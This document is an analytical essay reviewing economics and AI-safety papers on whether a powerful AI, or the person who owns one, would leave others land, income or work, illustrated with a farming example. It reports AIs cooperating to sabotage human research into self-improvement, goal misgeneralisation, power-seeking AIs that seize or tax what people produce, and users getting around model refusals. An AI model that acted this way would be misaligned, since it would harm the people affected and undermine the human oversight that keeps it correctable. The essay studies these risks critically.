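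According to Salib, Gans wrote the only earlier academic paper that formally investigated whether AIs would have an incentive to improve themselves. Salib says the paper relies on two strong assumptions: that an AI can improve only by creating narrower AIs, and that it can't align them. He calls both highly debatable, citing a 2017 review of AI safety papers on the web forum LessWrong. An AI seems to have an obvious advantage over humans in aligning a successor. A paperclip AI's objective is already code that it can copy, whereas nobody can write down all of Ada's values.

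Salib argues that copying an AI's code isn't enough to give its successor the same goals. If the objective gives each AI credit only for its own paperclips, the successor competes with its maker. Even if both share a single objective, the successor may learn to pursue something else that happened to earn rewards in training, which is called goal misgeneralisation. In one experiment he describes, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Similarly, a paperclip AI may have come to value bending metal, and its successor may come to value casting it. The AI can't copy its real goals into the successor because they are spread over billions of parameters that nobody can yet interpret.

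Much depends on the order in which an AI acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of doing so, and aligning what it creates. Salib thinks recognising the danger is the easiest, because most people can follow the argument, and alignment is the hardest. An AI that acquired the abilities from easiest to hardest would understand the danger before it could improve itself, and would wait until it had solved alignment. He therefore predicts that AI progress will level off at roughly human ability, "at least if the AIs have any say". He also thinks AIs might cooperate to prevent improvement, perhaps by sabotaging human research.

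The prediction is hard to test while people decide whether to train the next model. Faster progress wouldn't refute it, because AIs might be reluctant to build successors but have no say in the decision. This is also the main reason the prediction offers Ben and Cal limited comfort, since Ada can buy a successor even if her AI would prefer not to build one.

Salib thinks that if alignment turned out to be easier than he expects, humans would probably solve it first, which he regards as good news for humanity. It would be good news for whoever controlled the AI, but Ben and Cal would benefit only if the AI's goals included their interests.

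### When a person wants the power

Proposition 3 applies only to AIs that aren't already built to accumulate power. If a person builds an AI for that purpose, there is no cautious paperclip AI to prevent it. Gans therefore considers such a person a greater risk than the paperclip maker.

By his own reasoning, such a person should also hesitate, because a power-seeking AI would take her resources along with everyone else's unless it shared her interests. If she goes ahead anyway, Ben and Cal are in danger, whether she underestimated the risk, liked the odds, or found a way to make the AI loyal to her.

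### Better alignment and the neighbours

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine how an AI's loyalty to the group *A* that controls it could endanger everyone else. The AI serves *A*'s goals, and nothing limits how badly it may treat people outside the group. They don't think this danger follows from the meaning of "alignment", because *A* could include everyone whose interests matter morally. Whether better alignment makes misuse more likely is therefore an empirical question about the methods developers actually use.

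They find the trade-off plausible for several current methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind of answer they prefer. In constitutional AI, another model supplies most of that feedback. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly, for example to make it more honest or less inclined to seek power. All three give whoever applies them finer control over what the AI does. The developers of constitutional AI acknowledged that their method could also make harmful systems easier to train.

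Developers use the same methods to teach models to refuse dangerous requests, and such a refusal could protect Ben if Ada asked her AI to rob him. But users keep finding ways around the refusals, and anyone able to retrain the model can remove them cheaply. The protection is therefore weakest against the company that builds the AI. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also doubt that customers want an assistant that resists instructions. And if an AI readily accepts correction, as many safety researchers want, its owner can more easily repurpose it.

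They also distinguish an AI whose goals match its principal's now from one whose goals will keep matching as hers change. Suppose Ada is content with her 30 hectares when she acquires the AI but later wants Ben's fields. An AI that follows her changing wishes will try to get the fields for her, while one that still serves her original wishes won't, although she may then call it misaligned.

People outside the group can also suffer harm that nobody in it intended. Suppose Ada asks her AI to test the security of her farm's computers, and it also breaks into Ben's because they are on the same network. The AI has no hostile goal, and Ada never wanted it to touch Ben's computers. An AI that followed her wishes more closely would have left Ben's computers alone, so better alignment would help him, but only because Ada had nothing to gain from the break-in.

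How better alignment affects Ben and Cal depends on what the AI would have done otherwise. Suppose Ada can use 50 hectares. A loyal AI leaves her neighbours 40, a disloyal one that seizes everything leaves them none, and one too unreliable to get her any land leaves them their original 60. Alignment leaves them 40 hectares better off if it prevents a seizure, but 20 worse off if it makes a useless AI effective. If the AI is more than twice as likely to be useless as to seize everything, they are better off on average without the improvement. If Ada can use all 90 hectares, a loyal AI leaves them nothing, so alignment never helps them, and they lose all 60 of their hectares if the AI would otherwise have been useless.

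Some measures could reduce the risk from the AI without increasing the risk from its owner. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest slowing the race between developers, requiring outside experts to assess an AI's risks before its release, and making clear who is liable for the harm it does. Liability would give Ada a reason to limit Ben's losses even if she doesn't care about him. But it covers only losses that the law treats as wrongs, and being outbid for a field normally isn't one.

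## Why a dominant agent might leave others a share

Legal liability is one way to deter Ada from taking everything. Under premise 3, no such deterrent is strong enough, and nothing else makes it worthwhile for her to leave Ben and Cal a share. Affection for her neighbours could be a reason, but Thompson looks for reasons that would restrain someone who feels none. In his four models, a paperclip-making AI wants zinc that humans either own or have yet to produce, and it can pay for the zinc or take it. At first, humans can punish theft. Thompson then removes that power, their ability to leave, and finally the AI's long-term stake in what they produce.

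### When people can punish theft

In the simplest model, the AI moves first and either trades for zinc or steals it. If it steals, humans either do nothing or impose a sanction. A sanction means retaking the zinc and punishing the AI, for example by fining it, limiting its electricity or keeping a bond it had posted.

The AI gains *S* from unpunished theft and *E* from trade, and loses *P* from punished theft, where *S* > *E* > −*P*. Humans do best when the AI trades. They lose *H* if they ignore a theft and *C* if they punish it, so they punish only if *C* < *H*. The AI can predict this, so it trades if *C* < *H* and steals if *C* > *H*.

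Suppose Ada's AI could take a field worth 20 to Ben. If a lawsuit would cost him 5, he will sue, so the AI either buys the field or leaves it alone. If a lawsuit would cost him 30, he won't sue, and the AI takes the field, however large the fine would be. Thompson concludes that people may sensibly tolerate some harm from AI, just as societies tolerate some crime because preventing all of it would cost too much.

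An AI could exploit this by stealing in small pieces. If a lawsuit costs 5, the AI could take Ben's field in strips worth 4 each, and suing over any one strip would cost Ben more than the strip is worth. But Thompson's model covers only one theft. If Ben expects more thefts, he may sue over the first strip at a loss to prevent the rest.

### When people can leave

Now suppose the AI is too strong for any government to punish, but equally strong AIs control the neighbouring areas. Each AI can rob the people in its own area but can't rob the other AIs. The game repeats indefinitely. In each period the AI can trade, steal everything, or "skim", taking little enough that people would rather stay. People can accept what the AI does, try a sanction that won't work, or flee by moving part of their zinc production to a rival's area. Thompson assumes that they flee for good if the AI ever steals everything.

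Stealing everything gives the AI *S* once and a smaller amount, *L*, in each later period, because some of the production has left. Skimming gives it *T* in every period. Thompson assumes that *S* > *T* > *L* > *E*, so the AI never trades.

The choice between stealing and skimming depends on the AI's discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much one unit in the next period is worth today. A patient AI has a δ close to 1. Skimming is at least as good as stealing if

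*T*/(1 − δ) ≥ *S* + δ*L*/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *L*).

People stay only while the AI takes less from them than they would lose by moving to the next-best place, including whatever the AI there would take. The AI can therefore take almost that much. Competition protects people very little if every rival AI would also take a lot or if moving is very hard, and not at all if the AIs agree not to compete.

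The threat to leave also works better for zinc producers than for landowners. If Ben is a skilled grower, Ada loses his future harvests when he goes. But if she only wants his 30 hectares, his departure suits her, because he can't take the land with him.

### When there is nowhere to go

If people can't leave, one AI can collect from everything they will ever produce. Thompson argues that this gives it what the economist Mancur Olson called an encompassing interest. A ruler who lives off his subjects' output has a stake in keeping them productive. The AI can now trade, steal everything, or tax. Taxation takes part of what people produce and gives them nothing in return, but leaves them enough to make further work worthwhile. If the AI steals everything, people have little reason to produce much afterwards, so it again gets only *L* in later periods. People have no moves in this model, and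 the condition on δ is the same as before.

Suppose seizing everything yields 100 now and 10 in each later period, while taxation yields 40 in every period. Taxation is better for the AI if its discount factor δ is at least (100 − 40)/(100 − 10), or about 0.67. By taxing, the AI gives up 60 now and gets an extra 30 in every later period, a return of 50% per period, which only a very impatient AI would turn down.

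Now suppose machines can do some of the work on whatever the AI seizes. It loses less when people stop producing, so restraint becomes a worse investment:

| Yield per period after seizure | Lowest δ at which taxation wins | Return on restraint per period |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 25 | 0.80 | 25% |
| 35 | 0.92 | 8.3% |
| 40 | none | 0% |

In the last row, the AI gets 40 in every later period whether it seizes or taxes. Seizing also gives it 60 more at the start, so it does better by seizing, however patient it is.

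Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can keep backups and has no natural lifespan. He therefore warns that making AIs short-sighted, which some researchers hope would reduce their interest in power, could instead make a powerful AI more likely to seize everything. But an AI that could live forever might still expect to lose its position. If it has a 10% chance each period of permanently losing to a rival, its effective discount factor δ is at most 0.9. That is patient enough to prefer taxation if seizure yields 10 per period afterwards, but not if it yields 35.

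How much people keep under taxation depends on how much it reduces their production. Suppose they produce 100 units without a tax and one unit less for each percentage point of tax. The AI then collects the most at a rate of 50%, when people produce 50 units and keep 25. If they cut production by only 0.8 units per point, the AI collects the most at 62.5%, and they keep about 19. The encompassing interest gives the AI a reason to leave people something, but they can still lose most of what they had.

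Thompson extends the same reasoning to slavery. A patient slave-owner would provide food, health care and education if these raised output enough, and would avoid cruelty that lowered it. This reasoning gives the owner no reason to care for people too old or too ill to produce anything.

To encourage investment, the AI might also limit its own power, as rulers have sometimes done. It could fix its tax schedule in advance, for example. Ben might spend years draining a marsh if he trusted the AI not to take the whole gain. But an AI that nobody can punish for breaking its word may find it hard to convince him.

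### Payment before production

In the last model, the AI has no long-term stake. It gets only one chance to take anything from people, perhaps because many other AIs are competing for the same zinc. Thompson bases the model on the economist Peter Leeson's work on bandits in late precolonial west central Africa.

This time, people move first and either produce a large surplus for trade or make only enough for themselves. The AI can then steal from them, trade with them, or ignore them and use its time elsewhere. If there is a surplus, the AI steals it. If there are only subsistence goods, it gains more by ignoring people than by stealing from them, but it can also pay now for zinc that they will produce later.

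Let *E* be the value of the zinc to the AI after payment, *I* the value of ignoring people, and β the discount factor between payment and delivery. The AI pays in advance if β ≥ *I*/*E*. If *E* is 50 and *I* is 40, it pays when β is at least 0.8. People foresee this, so they never produce a surplus without payment. The AI can't steal zinc that doesn't exist yet, so people can bargain by refusing to produce it.

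Thompson says that people fare worse in each successive case, but this doesn't quite match the payoffs. If the AI pays in advance, people get the same payoff as from ordinary trade, which is more than they get from skimming or taxation. They do badly only if the AI is too impatient to pay, in which case it ignores them and they live at subsistence level.

The bargain requires people to be able to refuse to work. In Carbajal and colleagues' version of the jungle, the strong can force the weak to produce, so the weak can't refuse. The bargain also requires people to honour their debts. In Thompson's model, people always deliver because the payoffs don't count the effort they would save by taking the advance and producing nothing. If delivery took 10 units of effort and the AI could recover only 5 units of goods from defaulters, some people would default. An AI that expected this might not give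 an advance at all.

Ben and Cal can withhold only their work in this way, not their land.

### An AI that can do without people

Thompson's three conditions for the worst outcome were no credible sanctions, no exit and a short-sighted AI, but the table shows that the AI doesn't always have to be short-sighted. Patience restrains an AI only if it would get less without willing and productive people. If machines can replace those people completely, even a perfectly patient AI will seize everything when it faces no sanctions and no competition.

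Thompson briefly considers an AI that doesn't need human inputs. He thinks it would have little reason to steal but might harm people as a side effect of its work, for example by polluting. People could then pay it to pollute less, and they would be willing to pay more if the harm were greater. But it's hard to see what they could offer an AI that needs nothing they make. It may also still want their land, for example for solar panels.

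The main objection to Thompson's optimism is that the owner of capable machines may not need other people's work. Carvalho raises it about human owners. A feudal lord specialised in violence and couldn't grow his own food, so he depended on his peasants. Later elites needed workers and feared strikes and riots, which gave them a reason to support public education and democratic reforms. Carvalho argues that AI and humanoid robots could end both this dependence and the fear of unrest.

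In his example, a wealthy family owns a car factory and uses the profits from selling cars to buy food, clothing and the services of cooks and gardeners. With advanced robots, the family could convert the factory to make household robots, which would also grow food and cotton on the family's land. The family would no longer need employees or customers. Because it would make things for itself instead of trading, the state would have fewer transactions to tax and less money to support the people the family no longer employed.

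Carvalho presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic possibility. To become fully self-sufficient, a household would need an extraordinary range of machines, and it would still have to get computer chips, metals and medicines from somewhere. But Ada only needs machines that can farm Ben's 30 hectares to do without him, even if she still depends on the rest of the world economy.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader argument that doesn't require a dominant AI or a greedy owner. It argues that governments and markets serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. Workers receive about 60% of US national income and consumers account for about 70% of spending, so producers have strong reasons to make what people want. States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles one at a time, each replacement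 may make sense to whoever decides on it, but institutions gradually lose their reasons to look after human needs.

In the most extreme outcome Kulveit and colleagues consider, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials. People then struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is richer than ever. The argument also weakens Thompson's first safeguard. In his account, humans punish theft through their government when the harm exceeds the cost of punishment. But a government that doesn't need Ben's taxes or military service may care less about his losses than about the cost of protecting him.

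Some writers compare this situation to the "resource curse", the tendency of countries with valuable natural resources to grow more slowly and have more poverty than their wealth would suggest. A ruler who lives off oil can neglect schools without losing much income. In the same way, a state or company that earned its money from AI would get little return on investing in people.

The record of oil states is mixed, though. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain such differences by what rulers believe they have to do to stay in power. Rulers can therefore have a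 reason to provide for people whose work they don't need. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI could help governments predict and suppress unrest, and that automated security forces wouldn't refuse orders as soldiers sometimes do. Ada would have little reason to give Ben and Cal a share to keep the peace if her AI made them harmless.

### Comparative advantage and a living income

Thompson replies that even an AI that is better than people at everything could gain from their work because of comparative advantage. Its time and computing power are limited, so doing one task means giving up another. People give up less valuable work when they do simple tasks, so the AI can be better off leaving those tasks to them.

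Suppose Ada's AI can either weed 10 hectares in an hour or do engineering work worth 500. Ben can weed one hectare an hour and can't do engineering. Each hectare the AI weeds costs Ada 50 in lost engineering, so she gains by hiring Ben at any price below 50 a hectare, even though he is slower. He gains if the pay is more than he could earn elsewhere.

Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, discuss a version of this argument in which humans trade with ants. Even a vastly superior AI has other things to do, so it might find a use for much weaker workers. They suggest that a recent paper by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo can be read as a formal version of the idea. Restrepo argues that much human work may never be automated because it isn't important enough to justify the computing power, as Fortune (2026) reports.

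But people can have work and still not earn a living from it. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, concludes that wages would converge to the opportunity cost of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work. If another hour of computing costs Ada 10 and can weed 10 hectares, she won't pay Ben more than 1 a hectare. He still has a comparative advantage in weeding, but the most he can earn has fallen from 50 a hectare to 1.

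Restrepo also concludes that labour's share of national income would approach zero. A smaller share doesn't by itself make workers poorer. If they earn 60 out of a total of 100 today and 90 out of 10,000 later, their share falls below 1% but their income rises by half. Whether they can live on that income depends on what necessities cost.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that wages could fall below what people need to survive, even though they have risen through two centuries of automation. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human workers in all kinds of work. *On comparative advantage and AGI* compares workers with horses. People still keep horses, largely for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car. Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a job for everyone who wants one, or good pay.

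Competition for land could leave wages too low to live on. Suppose Ben no longer owns any land, and it takes half a hectare to grow his food for a year. If Ada's machines can earn 100 a year from each hectare, his food costs at least 50. If a machine can do his job for 20 a year, nobody will pay him more than 20. He can't live on that, even though he is still the cheapest worker for some tasks.

Ben could live on a wage of 20 if food became cheap enough. If better crops let him live on a tenth of a hectare, and a hectare can earn 100 in its best other use, his food costs 10. But if AI also finds uses for land that earn 300 a hectare, his food costs 30, more than his wage. Comparative advantage doesn't determine which of these changes comes faster. Ben would be much safer if he still owned his 30 hectares, since he could feed himself or collect the high rents. If Cal had always been a tenant,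 he would depend entirely on his wages.

The encompassing interest also depends on these figures. If feeding Ben takes land that could earn the AI 50 a year, and his work is worth only 20 to it, keeping him productive loses the AI 30 a year. Even a patient AI would rather have the land if it had no concern for him.

Carvalho adds that people's skills may change. He gives the example of Google DeepMind's AlphaCode, which performed about as well as the median participant in programming contests, and whose 2023 successor beat 85% of participants. A student who hears this may decide not to learn programming. If enough students do the same, the AI will outperform more of the next generation without improving, and people might lose even the skills in which they had a comparative advantage. But competition from AI can also improve people's skills. Carvalho notes that human Go players learned from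 the AI that had beaten their champion, and that one of them later beat a top program by exploiting its weaknesses.

### Whether the strong and the weak would trade

Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion about trade. In their model, a fixed total of money circulates among the parties, and each party spends a fixed share of its money on its own products and the rest on other parties' products. Each party wants to maximize its long-run average benefit per round, so it has to consider whether the money it spends will come back.

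Suppose Ben gets a benefit of *a* for each dollar he spends on his own products and *b* for each dollar he spends on the AI's. He spends a share *p* of his money on the AI's products, and the AI spends a share *q* of its money on his. In the long run, Ben has a fraction *q*/(*p* + *q*) of all the money, and his average benefit per round is

*q*[*pb* + (1 − *p*)*a*]/(*p* + *q*).

If each spends everything on the other's products, Ben has half the money on average and gets *b*/2. If he buys only from himself while the AI keeps buying from him, he ends up with all the money and gets *a*. He therefore buys from the AI only if *b* is at least 2*a*. The AI faces the same choice, so they trade only if each can at least double its benefit per dollar by buying from the other. Even then, not trading is still an equilibrium, because neither gains by being the only one to buy.

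Cai and colleagues also consider two strong AIs and two weaker humans, and assume that every buyer gets more per dollar from either AI than from either human. In equilibrium, the two groups never trade with each other. An AI that buys from a human could get more per dollar by buying its own products instead, and it would keep the money. Humans can't keep buying from AIs that buy nothing from them, because their money would run out. The AIs are therefore "useless" to the humans, contributing nothing to their welfare.

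This doesn't refute Thompson's argument from comparative advantage, because the argument depends on price changes and specialisation, which the model leaves out. In an ordinary market, Ben could lower his price until a dollar bought more weeding from him than from the AI, but in the model the benefit per dollar is fixed. The model also doesn't distinguish between kinds of goods, so Ben can't specialise in the task he is least bad at. Cai and colleagues plan to add different kinds of products and a growing supply of money.

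In the model, a buyer can still do better with a less useful supplier if that supplier spends more of its money on the buyer's products. In one numerical example, the buyer can get 9.8 units of benefit per dollar from one supplier and only 1 from another, yet does best by spending all its money with the second. The second supplier spends half of its own money on the buyer's products, while the first spends only 1%.

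If the groups don't trade, Ben and Cal are no worse off than if the AI didn't exist. They can still work for each other, which partly answers the fear that nobody would need their labour. But nothing in the model is scarce except money. In the land example, Ben and Cal can work for each other only if they have fields and food. An AI that has no use for them as trading partners could still take the fields, or buy them from a landlord.

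### When the AI serves a mortal person

Unlike Thompson's AI, Ada is a person who lives under the law. Even if a court couldn't control her AI, it might be able to fine her, imprison her or confiscate her land. An AI that serves her would count these punishments as losses. Thompson's sanctions model therefore fits Ada better than it fits a paperclip maker, unless her AI is strong enough to protect her from the courts.

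But the law mainly restrains theft. It doesn't require Ada to hire Ben or stop her from replacing him with a machine. If she has bought all the land, the courts will help her keep him off it.

Her patience is less certain than that of an AI with backups because it depends on her age. Suppose she can get away with seizure, each period is a year, and seizure yields 35 a year later on. Taxing is then better for her only if δ is at least 0.92. Suppose she also values next year's income 4% less than this year's and cares only about her own lifetime. If she is old and has a 6% chance of dying each year, her δ is about 0.90, so she does better by seizing everything. If she is young and that chance is 0.2%, her δ is about 0.96, so she does better by taxing.

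An elderly Ada might still look further ahead for the sake of her children. Property law can give her a reason to do so even if she has no children. The closest lawful equivalent of Thompson's tax is rent, and she can sell the right to collect future rent. A buyer would pay more for farms with productive tenants than for farms she had ruined, so she could benefit from the farms' future output within her lifetime. This incentive exists only if the tenants are worth more to the buyer than machines.

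The law also helps Ada limit her own power. She can give Ben a long lease at a fixed rent, and a court can hold her to it. Ben then has a reason to drain his fields, because he knows he will keep the gain. Thompson's all-powerful AI could make the same promise, but no court could enforce it.

Finally, Ada may want things that only people can provide. *On comparative advantage and AGI* mentions entertainment, professional sports and companionship as work that might remain for humans. Ada might pay well for a live concert even if her AI could play every piece better, whereas a paperclip maker has no use for one. But Ada can listen to only one concert at a time, so her taste for live music might give Ben a living and still leave Cal without work.

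## Land, places and ranks in fixed supply

Ada can legally outbid Ben for his fields, even though she can't seize them. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cal each earn 100 a year and rent the 90 hectares from a landlord who lives elsewhere. Each spends 30% of their income on land, whatever the rent. Together they spend 90 a year, so the rent is 1 per hectare and each has 30 hectares.

Ada's AI now raises her income to 1,000. She spends 300 on land, while Ben and Cal still spend 30 each. Total spending is 360, which pushes the rent up to 4. Ada gets 75 hectares, and Ben and Cal get 7.5 each. They earn as much as before and nobody has robbed or cheated them, but they have lost three-quarters of their land.

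| Ada's income | Rent per hectare | Ada's land | Ben's and Cal's land, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 200 | 1.33 | 45 | 22.5 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 75 | 7.5 |
| 10,000 | 34 | 88.2 | 0.9 |

The size of Ada's lead matters in this market, whereas in the jungle even the smallest lead in strength put her first. Ben and Cal keep spending on land, and their money always buys some, even when Ada's income is a hundred times as large as theirs. But Ben's 0.9 hectares may be too little to farm, in which case still having it hardly helps him.

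If Ada can use only 50 hectares, money also divides the other 40 differently than strength does. Ben and Cal get 20 each because they have equal incomes, whereas in the jungle Ben took all 40 because he was stronger than Cal.

### Tenants and owners

A higher rent hurts tenants, but it makes landowners richer. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models an economy with one good in fixed supply and one that automation makes cheaper, and keeps track of who owns the fixed good. Song used AI extensively for the derivations and says that the proofs still need a final check by hand, so the more elaborate results call for caution. The formula for who gets the fixed good is easy to verify, though. If everyone spends 30% of their money on land, a person's share of the land is

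0.7 × (their share of all other income) + 0.3 × (their share of land ownership).

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cal each earn 70 from work, and rent from the land makes up the rest of their incomes. Ada's AI raises what she earns from 70 to 970. The rent then goes from 1 to about 5.3 per hectare. It rises further than before because owners spend part of their extra rent on land. What happens to a neighbour depends on how much land he owns:

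| Hectares owned | Hectares used: before, after | Money left for other things: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21, 4 | 49, 49 |
| 30 | 30, 13 | 70, 160 |
| 60 | 39, 22 | 91, 271 |

In all three rows, people are crowded out from land. But a neighbour who owns 30 hectares lets 17 of them to Ada at more than five times the old rent, and he can buy over twice as much of everything else. He may well think the AI has left him better off. A tenant loses four-fifths of his land and gets nothing in return. This difference between owners and tenants affects a lot of wealth. EIG's podcast episode *The surprising economics of the world’s most valuable asset* (2025) cites an estimate that land makes up about a third of the world's wealth.

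### When cheaper goods make up for lost land

Ada's AI might also make other goods cheaper for everyone. The supply of tools, software and clothes can grow, and Ben benefits if he can buy more of them with the same money. Whether this makes up for his lost land depends on how much he valued the land.

Suppose Ben is a tenant who ends up with 7.5 hectares instead of 30, and his standard of living is measured by (land)^0.3 × (other goods)^0.7, which describes someone who always spends 30% on land. With a quarter of the land, he needs 4^(3/7), or about 1.8, times as many other goods to be as well off as before. For him to afford them, their prices have to fall by 45%.

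| Share of income everyone spends on land | Fall in other prices that compensates a tenant |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14% |
| 30% | 45% |
| 50% | 75% |

People who spend half their income on rent therefore need far larger savings elsewhere than people who spend a tenth. The formula also assumes that enough tools and clothes can make up for any loss of land, which is false if Ben needs 10 hectares to keep his sheep alive.

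Cheaper goods can change the rent of land. Suppose a household spends 70 on goods whose price then halves. If it buys one and a half times as much, it spends 52.5 and has 17.5 left over, some of which it will bid for land. If it buys three times as much, it spends 105 and has to bid less for land. More generally, Song's main result is that when automation makes a good cheaper, the rent of whatever is in fixed supply rises if and only if total spending on that good falls. If everyone spends fixed shares of their income, as in the land example, cheaper goods don't change the rent.

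AI can also invent new things to buy, which makes it hard to predict how spending will shift. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Phil Trammell imagined a Mongolian of the distant past trying to predict the effects of automation. The Mongolian might have expected people to have all the yurts, yogurt and horses they wanted and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people found many other things to want, and singers still get a negligible share of spending. New products would absorb money that might otherwise be spent bidding for land.

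A good can also get more expensive while its supply grows. Patel pointed out that an H100, a chip for running AI, cost more to rent in 2026 than three years earlier, even though the world had much more computing power. He attributed the increase to the rising value of what models can do with the chip. If Ada's AI can earn more from an hour of computing than Ben's can, she can outbid him for computing as well as for land, at least until supply catches up.

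### One house each

Land can be divided into plots of any size, but a person usually wants one house, one seat or one job. Piccione and Rubinstein consider a place with as many houses as people, where each person can live in only one house and nobody likes two houses equally. In the jungle version, people choose houses in order of strength, starting with the strongest. In the market version, everyone starts with a house and can trade it.

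We can find the market outcome by having each person point at the owner of their favourite house. Because the number of people is limited, the pointing must form at least one loop. Everyone in the loop takes the house they pointed at and leaves, and the others point again. If Ada wants Ben's house, Ben wants Cal's and Cal wants Ada's, all three get their favourites. If they all want Ben's lakeside house, Ben points at himself and keeps it. However well Ada's AI negotiates, it has no house to offer that Ben would prefer to his own.

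Richter and Rubinstein note that in such exchanges, someone who starts with a better house can finish with a worse one, because the house she likes more may appeal less to everybody else. Suppose Ada's AI swaps her cottage for one she slightly prefers, but Cal wanted the old cottage. Cal no longer has a reason to point at her, so the loop breaks and she doesn't get Ben's house.

Barter protects Ben because Ada can only offer him another house. That changes with gold, as in Piccione and Rubinstein's example of a chief who sells his houses to merchants. The richest merchant gets his favourite house, the next richest gets his favourite among the rest, and so on. Suppose some merchant doesn't get the house this order gives him, and take the richest such merchant. Everyone richer has the house the order gives him, so a poorer merchant must have this merchant's house. The poorer merchant can't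 have paid more gold than he owned, so the richer one could have afforded the house and would have bought it.

When people compete for a single thing, only the order of their wealth matters. If Ada has 101 pieces of gold, Ben has 100 and Cal has 90, and they all want the lakeside house, Ada gets it. In the land market, incomes of 101, 100 and 100 would have given her 30.2 hectares, instead of the 30 she would have had with equal incomes. An AI that makes its owner slightly richer than everyone else is therefore much more disruptive when people compete for a single thing than when they compete for quantities.

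The example leaves out two things that could protect the other buyers. The merchants have no other use for gold, so each will pay everything he has, but Ada may prefer to spend her money on her forest. The chief also has no attachment to the houses, whereas if Ben already owns the lakeside house and loves it, he can refuse to sell. He could still lose it to her if he rents it or was hoping to buy it.

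### How far one person can push the others

Suppose 100 people want 100 flats, all agree on which are better, and each may have one. They choose in order of strength or wealth. Ada starts 40th, and her AI moves her to first.

Moving from 40th to first gets her the best flat. The 39 people who used to choose before her each get the flat one place below their old one. As with land, the 60 people behind her lose nothing, because those ahead of them still take the same 40 flats. In general, the most damage an AI can do by moving someone from rank *r* to first, however powerful it is, is to push *r* − 1 people down one place each, and everyone lower keeps what they had.

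If everyone agrees on how much money each flat is worth, the other people's losses add up to exactly what Ada gains. Suppose the best five flats are worth 100, 90, 80, 40 and 30, and she moves from fourth to first. She gains 60, while the three people she passes each move down one place and lose 10, 10 and 40, a total of 60. Moving down one place can be a small or large loss, depending on how much worse the next flat is.

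Dropping a place does the most harm to the last person on a short list. If there are only three posts for the 100 people, and Ada moves from 40th to first, the person who was third gets no post. The people who were first and second each drop a place but still get posts, and nobody else loses one because those ranked below third had none to begin with.

The effects are less predictable when tastes differ. Suppose Ada's old flat was her second choice, and she leaves it for the one Ben would have had. If Ben doesn't want her old flat, he may take one somebody far down the list was going to get. That person could end up in Ada's old flat and might like it better or worse. People below Ada are certain to be unaffected only if everyone has the same tastes. But if nobody else wants Ada's favourite flat, her rise harms no one.

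All this assumes one flat per person. If Ada can take the best *m* flats, the people she overtakes each drop *m* places and the people already below her drop *m* − 1, which leaves the last *m* − 1 people without a flat.

| Ada takes | The 39 people she overtakes | The 60 people below her |
|---|---|---|
| 1 flat | drop 1 place | no change |
| 10 flats | drop 10 places | 51 drop 9 places, 9 have no flat |

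If each person can hold only one flat, the loss is small and falls on people who were better placed than Ada. Without that limit, the weakest people lose their homes. Ada may let her nine spare flats to them, but then they have to pay her rent.

Only a law or how much Ada wants can limit the number of flats she has. The length of a working day used to limit how many jobs one person could hold. A consultant could serve only so many clients, and the rest went to somebody else. If Ada's AI can do most of the work, she could hold ten such positions at once, and people lower down would lose the protection that limit gave them.

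### Goods whose value depends on rank

The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional goods" in his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth* without defining it precisely. Tyssedal's *What is a positional good?* (2025) reconstructs the idea as scarce goods whose supply cannot be increased, or can barely be increased, without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term. Hirsch's examples include Old Masters, suburban land and leadership jobs. The limit can be natural, or it can come from other people, as when so many tourists find a beach that it is no longer undiscovered.

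Land, places and ranks in fixed supply are positional because access to them depends on a person's position in the distribution of something else, usually money or qualifications. Ben's trouble is that his income is still 100 but has fallen from a third of the total to a twelfth.

Frank (2005), in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, argues that people care about how much they consume relative to others, and that they care more about this for some goods than for others. This leads to a spending arms race over the goods where comparison matters most, which he calls positional goods.

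Farmland is positional in Hirsch's sense even if Ada never compares her farm with her neighbours', but in Frank's sense only if she minds how much land they have. The difference affects what an AI could do about the shortage. Better crops can satisfy Ada with less land if she wants wheat, but not if she wants the largest farm in the district, because only one farm can be the largest. Greater wealth doesn't create more first places, and an AI that doubled everyone's farm would leave their ranking unchanged. Shaharit's *If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better* (2016), an essay that revisits Hirsch's book, takes its title from his image of the problem. Bostrom's hope that a tiny share of vast benefits would give everybody a very good life works for food and medicine but not for first place, because a tiny share of that is worthless.

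Wanting rank or exclusivity also changes what Ada wants for Ben and Cal. In *What will be scarce?*, an essay on the economics of advanced AI, Imas describes experiments with Kristof Madarasz in which people were willing to pay about twice as much for a product after learning that a random group of others couldn't buy it. The product was the same in both cases, and the buyers were anonymous, so they weren't paying to impress anyone. They seem to have valued owning something that others couldn't.

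If Ada is like these buyers, she is paying partly to keep Ben out. In the jungle model, she takes a field because she can use it, and she doesn't mind if Ben has one just as good. An Ada who values exclusivity might have her AI buy the remaining plots by the lake and leave them empty. She might also tell it not to build more houses there, even if building them would take no effort. But the experiments involved single purchases of ordinary products, so they don't show how much anyone would pay to keep neighbours away from a lake.

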